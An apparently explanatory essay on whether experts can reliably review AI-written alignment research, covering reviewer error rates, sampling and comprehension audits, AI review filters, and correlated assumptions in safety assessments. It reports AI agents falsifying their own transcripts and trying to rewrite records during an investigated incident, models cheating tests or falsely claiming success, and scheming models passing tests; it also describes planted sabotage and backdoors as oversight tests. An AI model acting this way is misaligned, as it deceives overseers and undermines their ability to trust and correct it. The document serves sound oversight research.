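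Researchers who use AI report spending a modest part of the time it saves them on checking its output. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, discusses a survey of 637 researchers by Google and MIT FutureTech. Respondents reported saving about seven hours a week, and nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output. A quarter of seven hours is 1.75 hours. This fits Leike's claim that checking takes less labour than producing, although the survey doesn't show whether respondents checked enough.

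Academic science divides the work of reviewing its research among many people. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated that reviewers worldwide spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. At 2,000 working hours a year, that equals at least 50,000 people reviewing full time.

### How many errors a reviewer finds

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds. The most direct way to measure it is to plant known errors in a paper and count how many the reviewer reports. Medical journals have done this on a fairly large scale.

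Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The experiment tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper or when they have to sign their reports, and neither made a difference.

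In a later trial, described in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Nearly a quarter of reviewers found at most one error in a paper that contained nine significant ones, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026).

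Schroter and colleagues gave some of the reviewers a short course between the papers, either in person or as a self-teaching package, and it helped only slightly. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reaches the same conclusion from one trial with 418 reviewers. On average, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors (36%) and untrained reviewers found 2.7 (30%).

Giving reviewers a narrower job may help more. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), junior researchers using an online checklist were more accurate than the journals' usual process at judging whether reports of clinical trials left out required information. But the checklist only covers whether the information is reported, and a complete report can still be wrong.

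Detection rates of 25% to 33% probably understate what the reviewers could have found. A reviewer in one of the *BMJ*'s experiments explained why in a letter to Times Higher Education. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look for more. This counted as finding three errors out of eight, although the review did what the journal needed.

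One fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, so a paper with many flaws is fairly easy to stop. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each of nine errors, and noticing one does not affect the others, the chance of finding at least one is 96%. The real figure would be lower, because some reviewers miss nearly everything. In the 1998 experiment, 16% of reviewers found none of the eight errors, whereas an independent 25% chance of noticing each error would predict only 10%. If the paper has a single serious error, the chance of finding it is only 30%. Good agents would presumably produce more papers that are sound except for one such error.

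Reviewers who did not reject the papers noticed fewer errors. Schroter and colleagues' reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, where patients aren't assigned to treatments truly at random. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers spotted this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

It is hard to say how well these results apply to a group of alignment experts. The reviewers were ordinary volunteers for a medical journal, and a company would choose its group much more carefully. Its members would also have more time, but neither experiment tested how much extra time helps. On the other hand, much of alignment research lacks the settled standards that clinical trials have for what counts as a mistake.

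Reading more papers does not raise the rate at which reviewers detect errors. Suppose that five in every hundred papers contain one serious error each, and that a reviewer notices such an error 30% of the time. If one person reads each paper, a group with enough time to read all hundred will still approve three or four of the flawed ones. If the agents then write two hundred papers and the group doubles in size to keep up, it will approve about seven. Having several people read each paper could lower that number, but it multiplies the hours of review.

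### What happens when the volume rises

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting it. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

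The changes also became longer, and the average developer went from about 5,200 changed lines a month to 12,500. Reading all of these lines at 400 an hour would have taken 13 hours a month per developer before the increase and 31 after. A full-time reviewer could have kept up with twelve developers at first and five by the end.

As the pace of changes at the company increased, the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the increase, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

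Because the total had tripled, the number of changes with a human comment still rose by about two-thirds, but nearly all of that increase came from having more reviewers. Before the increase in total changes, nine out of ten changes with a human comment were completed within 63 hours of the first draft. In 2026, that took about 73 hours. These reviewers had their own code to write, so three commented reviews a month is far below what a dedicated reviewer could do. Still, the company got through twice as much work per reviewer without a noticeable increase in how much careful reviewing each one did.

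Journals have had a similar experience. NISO (2026), a publishing standards body, summarised a report on ScholarOne, a system many journals use to handle submissions. ScholarOne's pool of reviewers has grown by 54% since 2018, and invitations to review have more than doubled. But reviewers accepted 22% of invitations in 2024, down from 43% in 2018. If invitations only just doubled over those years, reviewers accepted about as many in 2024 as in 2018, despite the larger pool.

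Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same effect in open-source AI projects, whose code and reviews are public. They collected pull requests from 224 organisations and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026. In early 2024, when Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI use, reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 1.44 on changes with traces of AI use (36% of the early-2024 rate) and 1.82 on other changes (46%). These other changes almost certainly include some AI-written code too, since many tools leave no trace.

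Most changes still got a human review, though reviewers wrote less about each line. The share reviewed stayed at about 80% throughout for changes without traces of AI, and was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes. That difference disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each project by its number of regular contributors.

The monthly figures suggest that comments per line fell mostly because changes got longer. The average reviewed change was about 370 lines long in early 2024. By June 2026 it was about 600 lines without detected AI use and 770 with it. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, from roughly 1.45 to 1.1, and by nearly the same amount in both groups. Reviewers seem to have a limited amount of attention for each change and to give it little more when it is twice as long. New projects joining the sample explain little of the decline,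 because in the 332 projects that were active in every quarter, comments per line fell to 36% of their starting level for AI-assisted changes and 52% for others.

The projects also had 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 changes in one quarter. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only a fifth by June 2026. In the projects active throughout, humans still reviewed 44%, so much of the fall comes from newer projects. Bodkin and colleagues did not check how much of this code AI had written, but these accounts are probably the closest thing in the data to a company running many agents.

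### Why fewer comments need not mean more reverts

Despite all this, He and colleagues found no sign that code became more faulty. Reverts, which undo changes that developers discover were mistakes, fell slightly as a share of the company's changes while output doubled. The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon afterwards. In the two weeks after such a change, its author was more likely to submit a bug fix, but also more likely to submit a new feature, by nearly the same amount, because developers were busier overall.

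These results don't contradict the decline that Bodkin and colleagues found, because comments roughly measure how much attention reviewers pay, while reverts roughly measure what goes wrong afterwards. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with a human comment fell by almost half, while the share of reverts stayed roughly flat over the same months.

This could have happened for several reasons. Many review comments are about style or ask for an explanation, and a team can lose those without breaking anything. The AI reviewers may have caught mistakes that people used to catch, or the AI-written code may have had fewer obvious mistakes. In any of these cases, losing human attention would have done little harm. The company's data are not enough to tell which of these reasons is right, or whether reviewers' comments had ever prevented many reverts.

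More errors may also have got through without raising the revert rate, because a team reverts a change only if somebody notices the problem and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while changes of all kinds grew 1.8-fold. He et al. had no access to the company's records of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They describe reverts as a short-term measure that misses many defects, and they rule out only a sudden drop in quality. A steady rate also means more mistakes in total when output grows, and reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold.

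For automated research, the revert rate is most encouraging about code that fails visibly. If a bug crashes a training run, somebody will find it even if the reviewer missed it. A mistaken conclusion about whether a model is honest is easier to miss because the experiment still finishes and the paper still reads well. The company may have no reason to recheck the conclusion until the model is already in use.

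## Can experts check a sample and rely on AI for the rest?

A group that cannot read all of the agents' research can read a random sample and leave the rest to AI reviewers. The group uses the sample to estimate how good the work generally is, while the AI reviewers look for individual mistakes. How far this can replace full reading depends mainly on how rare the dangerous errors are.

### How many checks a sample needs

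Suppose a fraction f of the papers are faulty. If the group picks n papers at random from a very large number, all of them are sound with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one faulty paper is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For example, if a quarter of the papers are faulty and the group checks 17, that chance is 1 − 0.75^17, or about 99.2%.

Bodkin and colleagues use this rule to work out how many audits a company needs at failure rates of 5%, 10% and 25%. The same calculation gives the number of audits needed for rarer failures.

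| Share of work that is faulty | Checks for a 50% chance of finding a fault | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

For a 99% chance of sampling at least one paper with a given fault, experts need to check roughly 4.6/f papers, where f is the share of papers that have the fault. A fault that is ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as many checks. At four hours a paper, one person could do 17 checks in less than two weeks, but ten people would need 46 weeks to do 4,603.

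A single decisive error can be even harder to find. The bottom row of the table applies to a large body of work with many faulty papers, such as 100 in 100,000. If the agents write 1,000 papers and only one contains the decisive error, the group's chance of picking that paper equals the share of papers it reads. The group has a 5% chance if it reads 50 papers, and it would have to read 990 to have a 99% chance.

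A widespread fault is easier to deal with because one example can lead reviewers to the others. If agents routinely keep the luckiest of many training runs, a reviewer who notices this once can check every other paper for it. This doesn't work for a one-off mistake in the test that a safety assessment depends on, because there are no other examples to lead reviewers to it.

A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If 10% of the papers are faulty, a random sample of 17 will contain no faulty papers about one time in six. If 5% are faulty, this will happen about four times in ten.

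These numbers assume that the checker recognises every fault in the papers examined. Medical reviewers noticed only about 30% of the errors that journals planted for them. If a checker notices a fault with probability d, f in the formula becomes f times d. With d at 30%, the number of checks needed for a 99% chance of catching at least one faulty paper rises from 17 to 60 when a quarter of the papers are faulty, and from about 4,600 to more than 15,000 when one in 1,000 is. No sample is large enough to catch a kind of error that the checkers never recognise.

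Reviewers can improve their odds by looking where faults are more likely. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 papers are faulty, and that 1,000 papers show some warning sign, including 80 of the faulty ones. The fault rate among these 1,000 papers is 8% instead of 0.1%, so checking 56 of them at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one fault. For software and experiments, Bodkin and colleagues suggest warning signs such as a fast rise in a team's output, fewer review comments per line, or records showing that people rarely look at what their agents produce.

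The other 20 faulty papers in this example show no warning sign, so a group that reads only papers with the sign will never read them. The group therefore has to pick some papers at random too. Bodkin and colleagues also want a random portion so that auditors can follow trends. If failures become more common among papers that auditors chose on suspicion, the auditors may just have got better at choosing.

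### Questioning the people responsible

Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits for companies whose agents write more than people can review closely. The auditors take a sample of the work and test whether the people responsible understand it.

Auditors should know the field as well as the researchers do and preferably come from outside the company. They start by choosing a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may contain hundreds of agent runs, but the people who directed the agents and accepted the results are responsible for all of it. The auditors first study the contribution without telling the team. They may then drop the audit if the risk is low or the records show that people were closely involved, unless they picked the contribution at random.

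The auditors then call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has little time to learn the answers, and question its members for perhaps 90 minutes, much like an oral examination for a doctorate. Team members explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer, and they must say if they learned something only after finishing the work. Each important aspect of the work must have at least one member who can answer questions about it. Nobody has to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field understands.

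The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and one critical gap means a failure. In the invented case of software that forwards the best of many trained models, the auditor found the team lead's mistake only by asking what happens to training runs that stop early and then asking to see the code. This is why Bodkin and colleagues prefer an examination to a fixed questionnaire.

After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including release for internal use, until the team has closed the gap and the auditors have confirmed it. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw systems in use. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal. Because the pause covers internal use, it could stop a faulty model from joining the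 agents that assess the next model.

A team can pass an audit even if its research is wrong. In another invented case, an engineer sees a benchmark score swing by six points, runs the test again, gets a normal result and reports only that one. When questioned, the engineer cannot justify leaving out the first run. The team still passes because the engineer understands what happened and can discuss the weakness, and the auditors only recommend more rigour. A review group deciding whether to trust the score would need to be stricter. It would still have to look for errors, because the audit shows only that somebody could notice them.

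Nobody has tested the method at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot in which two full-time auditors would carry out 22 audits in about three months. If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, 22 audits have a 90% chance of including at least one failure. If no team shows any gaps, the auditors would not be able to tell whether the staff understand their work well or the audits are bad at finding gaps.

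The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or 45 hours for each audit. A company could run enough audits to detect a widespread loss of understanding, which is their main purpose. At 45 hours each, the audits needed for a 99% chance of finding a failure that affects one contribution in 1,000 would take one person about 100 years of full-time work. Audits might also help with contributions that nobody samples, since researchers who could be audited have a reason to keep up with their agents. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

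The method also requires a person who can answer questions about the work. If agents choose the experiments, run them and interpret the results, there may be no human who can explain the work, and every audit would fail. Bodkin and colleagues would accept that outcome, because they think people should have to understand the work until there is a strong case that AI review is safe without them.

### AI reviewers as filters

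Reviewers are likely to catch a rare error before release only if they check all of the work. People can't check work as fast as agents write it, but AI reviewers can.

Anthropic already has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, it found that this kind of review would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. That is useful, because skilled engineers had written the code and the checks of the time had missed the bugs. But the review would still have missed the other two-thirds, and ordinary software bugs are usually easier to recognise than a bad inference in a research paper.

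A review group needs to know how many false alarms a filter raises, as well as what share of errors it catches, because false alarms determine how much work is left for people. Suppose that 10,000 papers include ten with a decisive error, and that an AI reviewer flags nine of these ten but also 5% of the sound papers. The experts then have about 509 papers to read, which would take ten people around five weeks at four hours per paper. This is far better than random sampling. But only about one flagged paper in 57 has a decisive error, and people who have read dozens of sound papers in a row may stop reading closely. They will do better if each flag comes with a precise description of the suspected error, as Leike suggests for code.

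One faulty paper remains among the roughly 9,500 that the filter passed. If the experts also read 300 of these at random, they have only a 3% chance of picking it. The sample is more useful as a test of the filter. If experts who recognise every fault find none in the 300 papers, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the papers the filter passed are faulty. Sampling would therefore reveal a filter that was failing badly, but even if the experts found no faults, there could still be more than 90 faulty papers.

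Experts who read only flagged work can't tell what the filter misses. Anthropic's human reviewers, for example, see only the highest-priority transcripts that its monitoring system flags, so they can judge whether those flags are justified. To estimate how many bad transcripts the system misses, they would have to read some that it didn't flag.

### Finding out what a filter missed

Companies discover some errors later and can then investigate why their reviewers missed them. Anthropic did this with a bug in Claude Code, its coding tool. Several human and AI reviews, automated tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff had all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in an unusual situation, and the engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

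Anthropic then ran its AI reviewer again on the changes that had introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic then let the reviewer see more of the related code. This is only one bug, and the engineers already knew where it was, but it suggests that an AI reviewer's miss rate may no longer apply once the model or the material it can see changes, so a review group would have to measure it again each time.

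In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies regularly carry out such studies, which they call oversight effectiveness retrospectives. A company would take random samples of AI-generated work, such as code changes, analyses of experimental data and logs of how a training run was monitored. For each item, it would record whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped. It would also record every defect, how severe it was and whether it was found during review, before the work went into use or afterwards.

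The company could then compare the share of defective work, and how long the defects took to discover, across levels of oversight. If work that only AI had reviewed later turned out to have more serious defects than work that people had reviewed, the company would know that it was relying on AI too much. But the compared work has to be similar. Companies tend to send their riskiest changes to human reviewers, which could make human review look worse than it is. Assigning some work to reviewers at random would solve this.

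Chan and colleagues point out that people mostly agree on what counts as a defect in code but may disagree about a scientific paper. People may also discover a paper's flaws only long after publication, which can be too late for a safety decision. A retrospective also counts only the defects that some later check finds. If that check is another AI system with the same weaknesses, it will tend to miss the same errors, and the filter will look better than it is. Chan and colleagues also expect retrospectives to take companies more effort than their other suggested ways of tracking oversight.

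A company can test its oversight by planting errors instead of waiting for real ones to surface. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate test results in a copy of the company's research environment, then counting how many of these attempts the company's oversight catches. A review group could run a similar test for honest mistakes by adding known errors to papers before the AI reviewer sees them, much as the medical journals did. But a high detection rate on planted errors is good evidence only about errors similar to those people thought to plant.

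### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In the summer of 2026, three experts had to rely on AI to read almost all the records they were investigating. OpenAI had invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how its agents had behaved in a security incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they worked. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI with the records of about 1,200 agents, which had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. The records included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, one person reading full time would have needed more than 30 years to read them all.

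AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. In each of twelve sweeps, the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and rated what it found from one to five. Other agents studied the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators read many of the messages themselves, as well as parts of transcripts that the agents had mostly selected.

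This reduced the reading by a huge factor but still left too much. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve sweeps, Wijk and colleagues did not have time to read much of the analysis.

The investigators tried to check the agents' conclusions against the transcripts, but this was hard because short passages made little sense without the surrounding text. Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A sweep for deception missed that some agents had falsified their own transcripts to show a different command from the one they had run. A new sweep for this behaviour, with some follow-up work, found at least 96 cases, but it also missed some that the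 investigators knew about.

The summaries were also biased in the agents' favour. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators had another agent review the case, and that agent suggested the first account might have been too harsh. About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis, but they were not confident that they would have detected any.

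Random sampling worked much better for finding out whether the records were complete. At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the incident. They drew 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the transcript in which each one was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the main events, and the agent found the transcripts for only three of them. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six, which still meant that most of the relevant activity was missing.

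OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the agent traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a transcript in the set. It could not trace the remaining one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. A sample of 100 was enough because they wanted to know about the records as a whole, and because a person could check each answer at a particular place in a transcript.

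The same method could not rule out that a single agent had rewritten its earlier records without leaving a trace, though the investigators found many attempts and no successes. They trust their understanding of the incident less than they would for a simpler one that people could examine by hand. They also say that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI, but that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

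## Which errors would careful expert reading still miss?

Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers could take all the time they need, read every paper, rerun the decisive experiments and understand the code, and still approve a dangerous model, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. They might confirm that an experiment works as described but misjudge what it implies about the next model. Or they might judge every experiment correctly but make a mistake when combining the results.

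### From substitutes to a safety assessment

Researchers can't safely test a capable model where it could do serious harm, so they rely on substitutes. These include honesty tests and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them.

Suppose a model tells the truth on 98% of the questions in an honesty test. A reviewer can confirm the figure by repeating the test, but this doesn't show whether the model would tell the truth about its own plans when a lie would help it. The reviewer has to judge that without a score to check the judgement against.

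Combining the evidence takes judgement too, because several results may depend on the same assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues think people are systematically bad at both tasks, so errors will get into the assessment whether people or agents do the work. Agents that learn from human feedback pick up the reviewers' mistaken judgements as well as the sound ones. A company can't safely wait for later work to expose the errors, so its agents have to be good at these tasks before anyone relies on them. More human feedback won't make them good enough, because the reviewers' approval is unreliable.

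That leaves two options. One is to train agents on a related task that people can check, and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent might become good at designing new honesty tests by learning to predict the results of existing ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will only have learned to predict the results of bad tests. The other option is scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people judge work they could not judge alone, such as splitting a question into easier parts or having two AI systems debate it. Some parts will still be hard, such as judging how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about the next model. There is also no good existing method for recombining uncertain answers that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues consider both options open research problems.

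The weakest step in the argument is the one from flawed judgement to a catastrophically wrong assessment. Many errors would not change a release decision, and the argument includes no estimate of how many would. It does show that a reviewer's care is the wrong thing to measure, because a careful reviewer can be consistently wrong.

### Why agents' errors may be harder to find

Human researchers also misjudge evidence, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in agents' work may be harder to spot. The most important is probably that companies train agents partly on human approval. This training penalizes the errors people notice, so agents will make fewer of them, and a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones people miss.

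Suppose a batch of papers contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26. Then suppose that training eliminates errors like the 74, so that the next batch contains only 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones. The reviewers find 9 and miss 17. The number of errors they find falls by 88%, but the number they miss falls by only 35%, so the work has improved by much less than they would think. Their detection rate drops from 74% to 35%, although they are just as careful.

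Training only removes errors in this example, but it could also teach agents to make unfinished work look finished. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch this fairly easily when they know the task is impossible, but they don't know whether an open research question can be answered.

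Agents also make mistakes that people rarely would. An agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can read the name and learn the test's purpose. Few human researchers would do this, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from very small clues, so a model might identify a test from wording that looks ordinary to every human reader. Once reviewers know about such a mistake, they can look for it in every paper. But people who plant errors to measure a group's detection rate will mostly plant errors that people make, so the measured rate will be higher than the group's rate on agents' work.

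Agents built from the same model share training data and habits, so their work is likely to be more alike than different people's. Chen and colleagues found a lot of similarity in their experiment on ten alignment failures. Against sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Against power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The agents were following the dominant literature, as people often do, but on two other failures they changed their approach when something else worked better. Sharing a method becomes a problem if it has a hidden fault, because almost every paper on that failure will then have it. The runs with more varied ideas scored no better, so a company that looks only at scores has little reason to encourage variety.

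With enough time, reviewers could read a large volume of research without hurrying, but the evidence would be just as complex. Any two papers might share a weakness, and ten papers make 45 pairs, while a thousand make 499,500.

Finally, an alignment solution for systems far more capable than people might use concepts that no person has, or rules of thumb that an agent learned from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers would then be unable to follow the argument well enough to find its mistakes. This is still mostly a forecast. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that people could still understand what models were doing by reading the transcripts, and that AI help was useful because there was so much to read. The investigators who examined OpenAI's agents in 2026 had much the same experience.

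### How ten sound studies can mislead

Suppose experts initially think there is a 20% chance that the next model is scheming. Agents then run ten studies that look for signs of it. Each study has a 90% chance of a clean result if the model is not scheming and a 30% chance if it is.

Each study also depends on an assumption, such as that the model cannot tell a test from real use. This assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model will behave well during the test and get a clean result 90% of the time, just as a safe model would.

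All ten results are clean. A scheming model gets a clean result with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, and a safe model with probability 0.9, so one clean result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9 / 0.36 = 2.5. The odds start at 4 to 1. If the ten studies depend on ten unrelated assumptions, the odds rise to 4 × 2.5^10, or about 38,000 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to 0.003%.

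If all ten tests depend on the same assumption, there is a 10% chance that it is false and a scheming model does as well as a safe one on all ten. If the assumption is true, a scheming model has almost no chance of passing all ten by luck (0.3^10, or six in a million). Ten clean results are therefore about a tenth as likely from a scheming model as from a safe one, so they raise the odds that the model is safe only from 4 to 1 to about 40 to 1. The chance of scheming is then 2.4%, more than 900 times as high as the first calculation suggested.

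| Clean studies | Chance of scheming if the assumptions are unrelated | Chance if all studies share one assumption | Chance once experts learn that the shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.26% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 2.4% | 20% |

If all ten studies share an assumption, those after the fifth add almost nothing, and another ninety would leave the chance of scheming at 2.4%. A single study that tested the assumption could do far more. If it cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to 0.25%. A reviewer who read all ten papers closely would find nothing wrong with any of them, and might never ask for a study that tests the assumption.

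Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar calculation for safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are unrelated, but one time in ten if they always fail together. They compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many conditions that would defeat one, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, would also defeat others. They recommend often choosing a technique that fails for different reasons over a more reliable one that fails along with the rest. A review group could choose its evidence in the same way.

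Shared weaknesses can be harder to describe than a single shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be related even if no two of them are. For example, suppose two coin tosses determine whether three papers are wrong. The first paper is wrong if the first coin lands heads, the second if the second coin does, and the third if the coins match. Learning that one paper is wrong doesn't change the probability that either of the others is. Yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if their errors were independent. A reviewer who compared the papers two at a time would miss this.

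The relationships can also change between one model and the next. If many papers assume that a model can't manipulate its own training to protect its goals, all of those papers fail at once if the next model learns to do that. When Bowkis and colleagues posted a summary of their paper online in May 2026, a reader compared the problem to how banks priced bundles of loans before 2008. The banks' models estimated how closely the risks were linked using data from years when house prices only rose. The mathematics suited that data, but the banks' combined position was still disastrously wrong when prices fell.

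A company could have an agent choose a few key papers for the assessment. This would make the relationships simpler, but the experts would then depend on the agent's choice. For future research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has taught. A second agent would try to predict the original research's conclusions from them. Experts could read these few studies properly. But scoring the predictions would reward agreement with the original conclusions, so if those shared a mistake, the new studies would probably repeat it.

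### Would people be so trusting?

Another reader of the summary doubted that people would become overconfident. This reader expected people to know that agents' work contains mistakes and to give it less weight, perhaps treating millions of AI-written papers like thousands of human ones. The company would then mostly have poor evidence and would learn much less than it had hoped.

This is plausible, and a group that reacted this way would be safer. But giving each paper less weight doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. Suppose the experts in the ten-study example let each clean result raise the odds against scheming by a factor of only 1.5 instead of 2.5. They would put the chance of scheming at 0.4% after ten studies and below 0.01% after twenty, when the evidence would justify 2.4% in both cases. Since agents can always write more papers, the experts need to limit how much a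 whole body of related work can change their estimate, as well as how much each paper can.

The same reader noted that people who discount the evidence will stay close to their initial beliefs. An executive who initially put the chance of scheming at 5% and an expert who put it at 40% would then still disagree after thousands of studies, and the research would not settle whether to release the model.

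### Can iteration correct the errors in time?

Science has made progress despite poor individual judgement because researchers build on one another's results and discover which ones don't hold up. Bowkis and colleagues note that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in psychology, where they are hard to verify. A field's reliability can decline for a while without anyone being able to tell.

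Alignment researchers have already learned from failures. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike lists some faults of early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often rigged coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. People noticed these faults without a catastrophe. Leike thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable.

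Hubinger finds similar cases less reassuring. The misaligned behaviour that researchers had found by late 2025 was easy to detect, because models wrote their bad intentions down in their reasoning or misbehaved openly in invented scenarios. Correcting such visible faults is weak evidence about models that hide their intentions, and models were already getting better at recognising tests. Interpretability, which studies what happens inside a network, might still provide some feedback, since a model that pretends to behave well in a test may not be able to avoid thinking about the pretence.

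Releasing a model early leaves less time to find mistakes before they can do harm. Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months. Suppose people find a constant fraction of a field's remaining serious errors each month, and half of all the errors within two years. They would then find only 16% within six months and 29% within a year. Agents could repeat experiments faster than people do, which would help with errors that an experiment can reveal, but not with a mistaken assumption that all the repetitions share.

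*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, disputes the reasoning behind this critical period. The forecast assumes that AI capability limits alignment research, so the research will speed up as AI systems become more capable and more dangerous. The paper argues that useful progress depends on institutional capacity, and that structural barriers hold it back more than a lack of intelligence does. If so, a company can't count on its next model to fix a weak review process. People have to build a better one, for example by giving reviewers the power to delay a release while another team tests a shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues put more emphasis on training agents to make better judgements. The two proposals are compatible, but institutions take time to build, so a company that waits for better agents may not have an adequate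 review process when it needs one.

Carlsmith takes some comfort in other fields facing the same difficulties. Carlsmith expects commercial pressure to improve how research is evaluated in biology, physics and computer science, and argues that much alignment research resembles work in these fields. But Carlsmith adds that mistakes in other fields may matter less than mistakes in alignment, and that the improvements may come too late if AI research speeds up before the rest of science does.

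### Which questions can become crisp?

Researchers can make some of these judgements easier by turning them into measurements. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about automating research that people can't check. Chen and colleagues used short training runs, which suit failures that show up quickly. Observing failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days would take many long runs, and they expect progress on these failures to be slower than progress on capabilities.

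Model organisms help because the researchers who build them know what flaw they planted. If they give a model a hidden goal, they can count how often a detection method finds it. Hubinger expects such tests to provide the strongest evidence about future training methods once people can no longer tell directly whether a model is aligned. Researchers must still judge whether a hidden goal that arose on its own would look like the one they planted.

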